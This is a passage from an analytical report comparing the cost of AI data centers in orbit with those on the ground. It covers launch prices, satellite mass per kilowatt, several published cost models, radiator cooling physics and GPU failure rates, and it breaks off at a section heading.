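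Interest makes orbit less competitive because a satellite operator pays for the launch before the satellite earns anything, while the operator of a data center on the ground pays for electricity month by month. Nishball and colleagues use a cost of capital of 10.3% a year for data centers on the ground. At that rate, five years of electricity payments totaling $2,630 are worth about $1,980 upfront, which lowers the break-even launch price from $263 to $198.

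### How heavy is a kilowatt?

Launch cost is proportional to weight, so kilograms per kilowatt matter as much as the price of the rocket. Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt looks very hard to achieve, because the solar array alone could account for most or all of that weight.

Forethought worked from the specifications of SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite, whose solar array weighs 554 kg and covers 257 square meters. Panels like these would weigh 17.6 kg for each kilowatt they supply continuously, including extra area to make up for five years of wear. Forethought also designed a stripped-down array, at the limit of what it thought possible, that would weigh 8.4 kg per kilowatt. This would leave 1.6 kg of Musk's allowance for the chips, radiators, frame, thrusters and lasers.

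SpaceX's published figures for AI1 imply 14 to 18 kg per kilowatt, or 1.7 to 2.1 tons for the whole satellite. Its 600 square meters of panels would weigh about 1.3 tons if they were as heavy per square meter as the V3's, or about 0.7 tons with Forethought's lighter design. AI1's published weight is therefore plausible only if SpaceX has made the panels much lighter than the V3's or kept the rest of the satellite remarkably light.

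Outside analysts expect heavier satellites. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated that a generic one-megawatt spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Solar panels account for 16.9 kg and radiators for 12.5 kg. The remaining 5 to 30 kg covers the structure, thrusters, communications, shielding and housing for the chips. Turyshev used 40 kg per kilowatt as a representative figure.

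Nishball and colleagues put the cost of launching a 30.5 kW satellite at $1.6 million. They give a price of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which implies a satellite mass of 29 to 37 kg per kilowatt. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that launching 1 GW would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights carrying some 23 tons each, or 23 kg per kilowatt.

| Source of the weight | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch cost per kilowatt at $1,500/kg | Break-even launch price with electricity at 6 cents |
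|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's memo | 10 | $15,000 | $263/kg |
| SpaceX's figures for AI1 | 14–18 | $21,000–27,000 | $146–188/kg |
| Bain & Company | 23 | $34,500 | $114/kg |
| Nishball and colleagues | 29–37 | $43,500–55,500 | $71–91/kg |
| Turyshev's representative case | 40 | $60,000 | $66/kg |

SpaceX knows its own hardware better than outsiders do, and Turyshev was not describing any particular company's design. But SpaceX has not yet flown an AI1, and satellites often get heavier between design and launch. A figure between SpaceX's and Turyshev's seems the safest assumption.

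Weight matters less as launch gets cheaper. Launching 1 GW of hardware that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt rather than 10 costs an extra $45 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, but only $3 billion at $100 per kilogram.

### What SpaceX charges and what it pays

The $1,500 in this sum is lower than what most customers pay. SpaceX's 2026 price sheet lists a dedicated Falcon 9 launch at $74 million, according to the trade site New Space Economy. The rocket can lift up to 22,000 kg to low Earth orbit if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster, so even a full load costs about $3,360 per kilogram. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives a slightly lower $2,700 to $3,000.

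Small satellites that share a rocket cost more per kilogram to launch. New Space Economy reports that in February 2026 SpaceX charged $350,000 for up to 50 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit, the kind AI1 needs, and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. Anton Shilov used the same rate in his Tom's Hardware article on Altman's remarks, but nobody launching thousands of AI satellites would pay it.

The lowest published price is for Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues (2026) at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, calculate it at $1,400 per kilogram if SpaceX recovers the boosters and $2,350 if it doesn't. They took the launch prices from a 2018 tweet by Musk and divided both by the same 64-ton payload. A rocket that saves fuel for landing can't carry as much, so $1,400 is probably too low.

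Jones and colleagues point out that prices per kilogram are also based on a full rocket. To fill a Starship that can lift 100 tons, SpaceX would have to fit 47 to 58 folded AI1 satellites into about 1,000 cubic meters of cargo space, or roughly 20 cubic meters each. If the satellites took up more room, the rocket would run out of space before it reached its weight limit, and each kilogram would cost more to launch.

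SpaceX doesn't have to pay its own list price. It counts launch as part of the cost of a Starlink satellite and books no revenue for the flight, according to its share-sale filing, quoted by Live in the Future. The filing doesn't give the cost of a Falcon 9 launch, according to New Space Economy, so outsiders have to estimate it. Live in the Future, a little-known website, cites estimates of $15 million and $28 million.

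A Starlink flight carries at least 16 tons if it holds 20 satellites of 800 kg each. On that basis, SpaceX pays between $940 and $1,750 per kilogram. Forethought's $1,500 and the $1,400 to $1,800 that Nishball and colleagues use are much closer to this range than to the list price. Bain's figure of $600 per kilogram would require a flight to cost less than $14 million, which is below the lowest estimate.

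For Starmind, SpaceX's own launch cost is the better number to use, whereas a company such as Google would have to pay the market price. If customers are waiting for rockets, the income SpaceX loses by using flights for its own satellites is also a cost.

The one contract price for Starship is $90 million, which the space company Voyager Technologies is to pay for a dedicated launch. Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, found the figure in the company's annual report. The price works out to $600 per kilogram with a 150-ton payload, or $900 with the 100 tons expected of the version now in testing. Even at $600, launching Musk's 10 kg would cost $6,000, more than twice the price of five years' electricity.

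SpaceX's cost for a Starship flight could be much lower than that. Forethought assumes that the rocket costs $90 million to build, $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the upper stage, and then varies how often SpaceX reuses each:

| How SpaceX uses Starship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Throws away both stages | $95 million | $475 |
| Flies the booster 10 times, throws away the upper stage | $41 million | $228 |
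| Flies both stages 10 times | $14 million | $93 |
| Flies both stages 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 |
| Flies both stages 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 |

Reusing the booster saves the most, about $250 per kilogram. Also flying the upper stage ten times saves another $135, but SpaceX finds that stage harder to recover. Fuel and ground operations set a minimum of about $13 per kilogram. The Next Web reports SpaceX's target as $10 to $100, which would require about 100 flights per vehicle. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, SpaceX's share-sale filing discusses cutting the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more. A 99% cut from the historical average of $18,500 cited in the filing would bring the cost to $185 per kilogram.

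### What the comparison leaves out

Altman compared only the costs of launch and power. The total cost also includes the building or satellite, the staff who run it, and the chips, which are the largest expense.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a 1 GW data center costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with equipment purchases spread over the equipment's useful life. Servers make up 60% of that total. Based on Epoch's inputs, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7%. A satellite with free power that cost the same as a ground data center in every other respect would therefore be only 7% cheaper.

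The share is similar in the SemiAnalysis model. Nishball and colleagues estimate that running one of Nvidia's B300 GPUs on the ground costs $2.37 an hour. Servers and networking account for $1.81 of this, the building and its equipment for $0.36, and running costs, mainly electricity, for $0.21. Even if SpaceX could build, launch and operate the rest of the satellite for nothing, it would still have to buy the servers and networking, so it could save at most about 24%.

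Expensive chips make delay costly. Nishball and colleagues estimate that bringing 200 megawatts online six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, which is almost as much as five years of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Musk is right that companies will soon be unable to build fast enough on the ground, the time saved by building in space could matter as much to the economics as free sunlight. But a company gains from an early start only if it has chips ready to install, and for now chips are the scarcer item.

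A short server life in orbit can cost more than free power saves. According to Epoch, the yearly cost of the data center it modeled falls from $8.5 billion to about $7 billion if the servers last seven years. That saves $1.5 billion a year, about two and a half times the electricity bill. A company can keep servers running that long on the ground, but not on satellites that wear out after five years.

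Launch accounts for only about half the cost of a data center satellite, excluding its servers. Nishball and colleagues estimate this cost at $3.1 million for their 30.5 kW satellite, with $1.6 million for launch and $1.5 million for the satellite itself, including solar panels, radiators, structure and testing. The equivalent share of a building on Earth costs $382,000 and lasts three times as long. Even if SpaceX launched this satellite for free, computing in orbit would cost about $5.40 per GPU-hour, more than twice as much as on the ground.

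Orbit looks better when compared with a data center on Earth that has no grid connection. Forethought estimates that the equipment to supply one kilowatt around the clock from solar panels and batteries alone would cost about $20,300. Adding a gas turbine for bad weather lowers that to about $5,600. A Starlink-type array in orbit costs about $1,200 to make and weighs 17.6 kg. It would match the cost of the solar-and-gas system at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and that of the solar-and-battery system at almost $1,100 per kilogram.

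Those thresholds are too favorable to orbit for two reasons. They cover only the satellite's power supply, not the rest of it. Forethought also spreads the full price of the ground equipment over only five years, though solar panels on Earth last for decades. If the solar-and-gas system lasted 20 years and capital cost 10.3% a year, the break-even launch price would drop from $250 to about $75.

### The full cost models

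Forethought's totals do count the longer life of equipment on the ground. They cover 1 GW of computing over five years and include $25.6 billion for chips and other computer hardware in every scenario. A data center on the grid costs $37.6 billion. One that generates its own electricity costs $36.8 billion with solar panels, batteries and gas, or $42.5 billion with only solar panels and batteries.

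In orbit, the total would be $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, which is 28% more than on the grid. It would fall to $35.0 billion at $100 per kilogram, 7% less than on the grid, and to $30.3 billion at $50, 19% less. Part of this drop comes from lighter servers, which Forethought assumes weigh 17% less than those on the ground in the $100 scenario and 54% less in the $50 one.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that computing with what a company could build in 2026 would cost $8.64 per GPU-hour in orbit, against $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for spare chips and time lost to radiation raises those figures to $10.91 and $2.49. In their base case, orbit is about 30% more expensive than the ground by the early 2030s and costs the same around 2040. In their "Elon Musk scenario", where building on the ground gets harder and more expensive, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s.

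SemiAnalysis describes both scenarios as upside cases. Both assume that engineers largely solve the problems of radiation and chip failure by about 2040, and that launch, radiators and solar arrays all become much cheaper. The 2040 forecast is therefore optimistic.

Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, built an online calculator that makes the same comparison. In early 2026, its baseline was $42.4 billion for 1 GW in orbit, almost three times the cost on Earth, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. That implies about $15 billion on Earth. Forethought allows $25.6 billion for the computer hardware alone, so McCalip's totals almost certainly exclude it. Adding that hardware to both totals makes orbit about 1.7 times as expensive as Earth, instead of almost three times.

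Google used a simpler test when it announced Project Suncatcher. It calculated that if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, which it thought could happen by the mid-2030s, launching and running a satellite would cost about as much per kilowatt each year as a ground data center spends on energy. This test is close to Altman's comparison, and its result is in the same range as the one-kilowatt calculation for a light satellite. It doesn't show that a whole data center would cost the same in space as on Earth.

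Turyshev asked how much a company could spend on building and launching a satellite and still match the cost of a ground facility, leaving out the chips. He put the cost of that facility, including its electrical equipment and cooling, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If the satellite has a mass of 40 kg per kilowatt, the company could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch it. Every $1,000 per kilowatt the company spends on operations and links to the ground lowers this limit by $25 per kilogram.

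Turyshev's upper limit is higher than the $66 in the one-kilowatt calculation because he counts the whole facility on the ground, not only its electricity. But that limit has to cover the satellite as well as the launch. The satellite that Nishball and colleagues describe would cost roughly $1,300 to $1,700 per kilogram to build, which exceeds the limit even before launch costs. Turyshev's comparison of upfront costs also doesn't reflect how much longer a building lasts than a satellite. He accounts for satellite losses separately, and finds that a 10% yearly risk of losing a satellite would raise the cost of the computing it delivers over five years by 27%.

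The most favorable figure for Musk comes from *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). Van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, accepts Musk's estimate of 10 kg per kilowatt and a future launch cost of $200 per kilogram. Launching 1 GW would then cost $2 billion, which he calls modest beside the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of building a data center of that size on Earth.

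That comparison makes launch look cheaper than it is. The $35 billion to $60 billion includes $12 billion to $20 billion of computer hardware that a company would also need in orbit, and van Berkel doesn't price the satellites. The launch bill would be $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion with AI1's published weight, and $8 billion with Turyshev's 40 kg. It would be fairer to compare launch with electricity, which van Berkel puts at $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. Launch would cost less than that on his assumptions, but it could cost far more with a heavier satellite.

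Bain estimates that a 100-megawatt group of satellites would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than a ground data center today. It expects orbit to become competitive by the mid-2030s if launch costs fall to between $50 and $100 per kilogram. Its claim that launch would cost more than the computer hardware at $600 per kilogram doesn't fit well with its estimate of 1,000 flights per gigawatt. That estimate implies a launch cost of about $1.4 billion for 100 megawatts, while the hardware would cost some $2.6 billion at Forethought's prices.

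| Model | On the ground | In orbit | Main assumptions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, May 2026 | $37.6 billion for 1 GW over five years | $48.2 billion at $250/kg; $35.0 billion at $100/kg; $30.3 billion at $50/kg | Chips included; satellites last 5 years, ground facilities 20 | About $100/kg |
| Nishball and colleagues, June 2026 | $2.37 per GPU-hour | $8.64 per GPU-hour | Chips included; satellites last 5 years at first, buildings 15; capital costs 15% a year in orbit, 10.3% on the ground | About 2040; nearly equal by the early 2030s in the Musk scenario |
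| McCalip, early 2026 | About $15 billion for 1 GW | $42.4 billion | Chips apparently left out | None given |
| Google, November 2025 | Energy only | Launch and operation | Yearly cost per kilowatt | $200/kg |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt | Depends on launch and building costs | Chips left out; 40 kg per kilowatt | $250–1,000/kg for launch and satellite together |
| van Berkel, July 2026 | $35–60 billion to build 1 GW | $2 billion for launch alone | 10 kg per kilowatt; launch at $200/kg; no price for the satellites | None given |
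| Bain & Company | Baseline | About 50% more per kilowatt | 100 megawatts; launch at $600/kg | $50–100/kg |

### Why the totals differ

Forethought finds that data centers in orbit could soon be cheaper than those on Earth, while SemiAnalysis finds that they now cost almost four times as much. Much of the difference comes from the dates they assume. Forethought prices satellites that a mature industry might launch on a reusable Starship, whereas SemiAnalysis prices one that a company might launch on a Falcon 9 this year. Their results are closer when their assumptions are more alike. At a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, Forethought's orbital data center is 28% more expensive than one on the grid. SemiAnalysis, which cites $250 as the Starship launch cost that SpaceX envisions, finds a gap of about 30% in the early 2030s.

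The biggest remaining disagreement is over the cost of building the satellite. In Forethought's $100 scenario, everything except the computer hardware comes to $9,400 per kilowatt, including launch and an allowance for failed chips. Nishball and colleagues put today's satellite at about $49,000 per kilowatt before launch. Forethought's figure requires mass production on a scale that no satellite maker except SpaceX has approached.

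A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Forethought's analysis also appeared, thought the analysis assumed far too low a cost for satellites. As the commenter understood it, Forethought allows about $4 per watt for the satellite apart from its solar panels, radiators and chips, roughly a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge now. SpaceX makes thousands of satellites a year, while ordinary suppliers make small numbers, so its costs are probably well below theirs. It is unclear whether they could fall to a hundredth.

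The cost per GPU-hour also depends heavily on the satellite's lifetime and the cost of capital. Nishball and colleagues assume that early satellites last five years and that investors will at first want a return of 15% a year because the business is new and risky. At the $3.1 million price, the satellite and its launch then cost $6.29 per GPU-hour. If investors accepted the 10.3% they want on the ground, that would fall to about $5.70. If the satellite also lasted 15 years, like a building, it would fall to about $2.90.

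SpaceX can address each of these. Nishball and colleagues expect the rate of return investors demand to fall to the level for data centers on the ground within about ten years, and they assume a ten-year life for satellites launched from 2032 on. But a longer life is less valuable than it looks, because the chips would be out of date long before the solar panels failed, whereas a company on the ground can put new chips in an old building.

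The AI1 satellite gives an idea of how far SpaceX has to cut launch prices. At Forethought's prices, the computer hardware for a 120 kW satellite would cost about $3.1 million. Launching the satellite at $1,500 per kilogram would cost another $2.6 million to $3.2 million. At $100 per kilogram, a price Starship might reach by flying both stages about ten times, the launch would cost only about $200,000.

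Forethought's model puts the cost of the same amount of computing on the grid at about $1.4 million over five years, excluding the computer hardware. To match that cost, SpaceX could spend only about $1.2 million building and operating each satellite after paying $200,000 for the launch, with nothing set aside for failed chips. A satellite of that size would cost almost $6 million to build at the cost per kilowatt that Nishball and colleagues estimate for 2026.

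## Can a satellite get rid of the heat?

The laws of physics allow a satellite to get rid of its heat. A satellite with AI1's power would need a radiator of about 120 square meters, much smaller than its solar panels. The harder problem is making the radiator light enough. Altman did not mention cooling, but critics of Musk's plan often do. Forrester suggests that heat, rather than launch capacity, could be the real bottleneck, and Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit. Forethought notes that cooling is "often cited as a fatal obstacle" but thinks it could be cheaper in space than on Earth.

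### How large a radiator?

A satellite has no air or water around it, so it can shed its heat only as infrared light. SpaceX says on its website that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space". That is true in that a satellite needs no chillers, but SpaceX still has to launch the surface that radiates the heat.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface emits:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. White radiator paint has an emissivity of about 0.9.

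At 60°C, or 333 kelvins, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 emits about 630 watts per square meter. A flat radiator panel emits from both sides, so each square meter of panel gets rid of about 1,260 watts. AI1's solar panels produce up to 150 kW, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Getting rid of 150 kW would take about 120 square meters of radiator panel.

The radiator also absorbs heat from the sun and the Earth. Forethought estimates that a white panel with one side facing the sun would absorb 137 watts per square meter. This estimate is a little low because it assumes that the paint reflects the Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, which Turyshev's version of the formula accounts for. With that correction, the radiator in the example grows to about 140 square meters. Turning it edge-on to the sun brings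 the area back down to about 125.

A poorly positioned radiator can absorb more heat, so it has to be larger. Turyshev calculates that a radiator needs 25% more area if it absorbs a fifth as much heat as it emits, and 67% more if it absorbs two-fifths as much.

AI1's liquid-fed radiator has an area of up to 110 square meters, according to TechSpot. If that is the area of one side and the panel radiates from both, the radiator would run at about 53°C under the average load and 71°C at peak.

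The best reason to doubt that heat is a fundamental barrier is that the radiator can be much smaller than the solar array. AI1 needs about 600 square meters of solar panel, and each square meter produces 250 watts. A square meter of radiator at 60°C can get rid of almost five times as much. Since the computers' heat comes from that electricity, the radiator can stay at about a fifth of the array's size however much computing SpaceX launches. The solar panels absorb some sunlight that they don't turn into electricity, but they shed that heat from their own surfaces.

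### Why not run it hotter?

A hotter radiator can be smaller because emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. At 85°C it emits about 840 watts per square meter from each side, a third more than at 60°C. The 120 square meters in the example would shrink to about 90.

van Berkel goes further and uses Musk's claim that GPUs can run at 370 kelvins, or 97°C. At that temperature, a 40 kW satellite would need only 19 square meters of two-sided panel, if the panel were a perfect emitter and absorbed no heat. At 60°C with an emissivity of 0.9, it would need 32.

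But a radiator has to be cooler than the chips, or heat won't flow to it. The temperature drops at each step between them: inside the chip's package, in the cold plate (a metal block with coolant running through it), along the coolant loop and across the radiator. Forethought estimates that the coolant is 15 to 25°C cooler than the chip. Since it expects modern GPUs to slow down at 83 to 85°C, it thinks the coolant can't be hotter than about 40 to 60°C.

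Pumping more coolant narrows the gap but uses more power. Water that warms by 10°C as it passes the chips has to flow at about 3.6 kg a second to carry away 150 kW. Halving the temperature rise doubles the flow, and Turyshev warns that pump power can rise faster than the flow. An operator could also install a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator and would let the radiator run hotter than the chips. Forethought looked at this briefly and concluded that it wasn't worth the trouble.

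Chips also waste more electricity when they are hot, because their transistors leak more current. Gaalema and colleagues estimated the effect for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. The table shows their figures for clock speed and the energy needed to produce one token, the small unit of text a language model reads and writes. The last two columns follow from these figures and the Stefan-Boltzmann law, if absorbed heat is ignored.

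| Coolant and radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter, each side | Clock speed | Energy per token | Chips needed for the same output | Radiator area for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°C | 523 watts | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 joules | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60°C | 629 watts | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 joules | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 85°C | 840 watts | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 joules | 1.76 | 0.94 |

Going from 60 to 85°C would shrink the radiator by only about 12% for the same output, because the chips would produce more heat per token. The operator would also need 50% more chips, which are already the largest expense. On these figures, 45°C is better than 60°C in every respect, including radiator size. The figures are rough, since Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from a single published operating point at 45°C, but they suggest that SpaceX has little to gain from a very hot radiator.

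### The space station's radiators

Skeptics often point to the International Space Station. According to Nishball and colleagues, its radiator system takes up 325 square meters and cost $340 million to $500 million, but can remove only 70 kW of heat, half of what one GB300 rack needs. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) implies a larger area. It lists six main radiators, each 23.3 by 3.4 meters, which together cover about 475 square meters and weigh 6.7 tons. That is about 10 watts of cooling per kilogram. Including four smaller radiators that cool the solar power equipment raises the figure to 13, the number Forethought uses.

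The station's radiators perform poorly partly because they are cold. They cool living quarters as well as machines, and NASA supplies the ammonia coolant at about 3°C. The ammonia can leave the radiators as cold as -40°C. A surface at that temperature emits about 150 watts per square meter, less than a quarter of what it would emit at 60°C.

They are also heavy, at 14 kg per square meter. Each panel contains 22 tubes made of Inconel, a nickel alloy, and the radiators fold up for launch. A panel this heavy would still get rid of more than 80 watts per kilogram if its whole surface could run at 60°C. The higher temperature alone would make it about eight times as effective.

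Forethought gets the rest of its improvement from lighter materials. It assumes carbon-fiber panels of 1.6 to 2.4 kg per square meter and adds 50% to their weight for pumps and pipes. This gives about 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C and 360 at 40°C. The 50% allowance looks reasonable, since the pumps, tanks and rotating joints in the station's main cooling system weigh about 44% as much as its radiators.

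Nobody has flown a radiator this light at the size a data center satellite would need. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and Forethought estimates that a complete system based on them would achieve about 90 watts per kilogram. Turyshev's one-megawatt spacecraft has 2,500 square meters of radiator weighing 12.5 tons, or 80 watts of computing per kilogram of radiator.

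*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes the lightest design, with computers strung along a cable in orbit. Its radiator would weigh about 5 kg and remove 2 kW of heat, or 400 watts per kilogram, but this is a preliminary estimate.

| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Mass for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 | 11.5 tons |
| Generic one-megawatt spacecraft | 80 | 1.9 tons |
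| Carbon composite, based on ground tests | 90 | 1.7 tons |
| Carbon fiber at 20°C, estimated | 175 | 0.9 tons |
| Lighter carbon fiber at 40°C, estimated | 360 | 0.4 tons |
| Tether design, estimated | 400 | 0.4 tons |

SpaceX's figures imply that AI1 weighs 1.7 to 2.1 tons in total. A radiator that shed only 80 or 90 watts of heat per kilogram would account for nearly all of that weight, so SpaceX needs one that performs close to Forethought's estimates.

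Protection against punctures adds weight. A tiny meteoroid or piece of debris can pierce a coolant tube, and the risk grows with the radiator's area. If a 110-square-meter radiator has a 90% chance of lasting five years without a puncture, Turyshev's 2,500-square-meter radiator would have a 9% chance at the same rate of impacts. He therefore recommends dividing large radiators into sections, so that a leak disables only one.

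AI1's spare pumping loops and shielding serve the same purpose, but all such precautions make a radiator heavier. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that replaceable panels and their valves and couplings increase the weight and make the pumps work harder.

### Combining the solar panel, computer and radiator

Gaalema and colleagues propose a satellite with no separate radiator. It would consist of about 16,000 panels, each 1.7 meters square and 6.4 millimeters thick, with solar cells on the front, chips in the middle and a radiating surface on the back. A vacuum gap would shield the chips from most of the heat of the solar cells, which run at about 66°C.

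Each panel would produce and use 1 kW. The back of the panel would be a vapor chamber, a sealed flat container that spreads the chips' heat using a little water. The water evaporates next to the chips, the vapor condenses on cooler parts of the panel, and a wick draws the liquid back without a pump.

The large radiating area would keep the chips unusually cool, at about 40°C. At 35°C, the back of the panel emits 460 watts per square meter, enough to remove the heat it receives from the chips, the solar cells and the Earth. Chips this cool would use 0.204 joules per token, about a quarter less than with coolant at 60°C.

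The complete satellite would provide 16 MW of computing and weigh about 150 tons. Unrolled, it would be 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long. The radiator accounts for 2.4 kg of the satellite's 3.15 kg per square meter, but it also serves as the frame that supports the solar cells and chips. The satellite would produce about 112 kW of computing per ton, or 8.9 kg per kilowatt, which is lighter than the 10 kg per kilowatt in Musk's memo.

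That result depends on custom chips, solar cells and radiators that do not yet exist, and on a Starship that can carry 150 tons instead of the 100 expected of the version now in testing. Gaalema and colleagues have not worked out how the long, flexible array would twist and bend, which they consider the most urgent structural risk. They also warn that the 3 millimeters of plastic shielding the chips from radiation may not be enough. Their study makes Musk's weight target look physically possible, but AI1 has a conventional separate radiator, so it gets none of the design's weight savings.

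### Hotspots inside the chip

Even if a radiator can handle a satellite's total heat, parts of a chip can still overheat. In AI GPUs, high-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and tolerates less heat. In *Space-CIM*, Mugdho, Hasan and Wang (2026) simulated a GPU modeled on Nvidia's A100, an older chip that draws up to 400 watts, connected to a radiator that could remove only 200 watts at 85°C.

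With the GPU drawing about 200 watts, the processor exceeded its safe limit of 95°C and heated the memory past its limit of 85°C. Hot memory has to refresh its data more often, so at 85°C it can supply data at only about 73% of its normal rate. To stay within the 200-watt limit safely, the GPU had to reduce its clock speed by more than half.

Mugdho and colleagues suggest using chips that calculate inside the memory, which spreads the heat more evenly. In their simulations, these chips performed 10 to 40 times as many operations per second as the GPU when cooling was scarce. The largest advantage came with a 100-watt radiator, which provides barely enough cooling for the GPU to run.

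The slowdown results more from the small radiator than from being in space. Mugdho and colleagues assumed that each square meter of radiator could remove 100 watts, but the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives about 840 watts from one side at 85°C. At their rate, cooling the GPU at full power would take 4 square meters. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a two-sided panel of about a quarter of a square meter could emit that much heat. With an adequate radiator, a GPU would not have to run at half speed, though engineers would still have to keep its hottest spots within temperature limits.

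### What cooling adds to the bill

A satellite can therefore get rid of its heat, but the radiators add mass and cost. In Forethought's cautious scenario, radiators make up about 13% of the satellite's mass and 4.5% of the total cost of the data center. In its middle scenario, which assumes a warmer radiator, they make up 8% of the mass and roughly 2% of the cost.

Forethought also considers a worst case in which nobody improves on 1990s designs and radiators account for 60% of the mass. It estimates that this would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on Earth. The real worst case is more expensive, because at the space station's 13 watts per kilogram, the radiators for one gigawatt would weigh about 77,000 tons and cost $19 billion to launch at that price.

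If radiators shed 175 watts per kilogram, as Forethought estimates, the same launch would cost about $1.4 billion. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, launching those lighter radiators would still cost $8.6 billion, nearly three times what Forethought allows for cooling on Earth.

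## What happens when a chip breaks in orbit?

A chip that breaks in orbit stays broken, and the operator loses its computing power for the rest of the satellite's life. Altman and SpaceX agree on this but disagree about how much the losses matter. The evidence suggests that the losses make orbital computing more expensive but do not rule it out. Most of that evidence comes from data centers on Earth, because operators have published very little about how AI chips hold up in orbit.

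### How often chips fail on Earth

Operators' records support Altman's remark that GPUs "do break a lot still", although only some of the recorded faults need a technician. Nishball and colleagues estimate that each year 3 to 6% of the GPUs in a cluster fail in a way that requires human intervention.

Much higher failure rates also circulate, but an interruption in training doesn't necessarily mean a dead chip. *From Detection to Recovery*, by the software company Lablup (2026), explains that the GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so a single communication error can stop all of them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Counting each one as a dead chip would give a loss of about 17% of the GPUs a year.

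Meta's newer records break down interruptions by cause. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a training job with about 32,000 GPUs. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused at least 32% of them, or 3 a year per 100 GPUs, which is at the low end of Nishball and colleagues' range. Many of the others came from storage drives, network equipment and software, which a satellite would also have.

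Restarting fixes many faults. Lablup tracked 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for 55 days in late 2025 and recorded 17 failures. Ten of them produced an Nvidia error code, and the recommended response to each was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. An operator could send any of those commands to a satellite. But *Leto* (2026) reports that at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, restarting the job on the same hardware was enough for only 22.7% of failures, though some of the others may have needed only a reset.

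IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required repair by the supplier, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

When a restart doesn't work, operators move the job to a spare server and have a technician replace the faulty part. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and Meta can hold GPUs on standby. Spares keep a data center on Earth running during repairs, which may take a while. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repair times for a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips depended mainly on outside service schedules. Once repaired, a server can serve as a spare again. A satellite can carry spares too, but nobody can repair its failed servers to replenish the supply.

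### What orbit adds

Some chips may fail before they reach orbit. A launch takes about ten minutes and subjects the satellite to up to 10 times the force of gravity, and individual parts can experience 50 to 100 times gravity, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). The startup Starcloud lost an Nvidia A6000 GPU during the launch of its first satellite, but the satellite still processed data in orbit, according to *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres* (The Next Web).

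Chips face much more radiation in orbit than on the ground. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or corrupting a calculation. This doesn't damage the chip, and error-correcting codes repair most flips in memory. A particle can also cause latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip. Switching the power off quickly may clear it, but otherwise the current can destroy the chip.

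Radiation also slowly damages chips. Electric charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers, so its transistors leak more current and eventually stop working. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads.

Temperature changes add mechanical stress, because materials in the chip and its connections expand and contract by different amounts. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite that runs its chips steadily should avoid most of this stress, except in the weeks around one solstice. Forethought points out that space also has some advantages for hardware, including the lack of dust and humidity.

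Manufacturers can harden chips against radiation, but van Berkel rules this out for affordable AI computing because hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind. He reports that Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two chips, whereas Nishball and colleagues write that Starlink did not need expensive hardened processors. AI satellites will probably also use a mixture of hardened and ordinary chips. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends hardened parts for functions where a fault would be most serious, and ordinary AI chips with error checks and spares for the rest.

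### Google's proton-beam test

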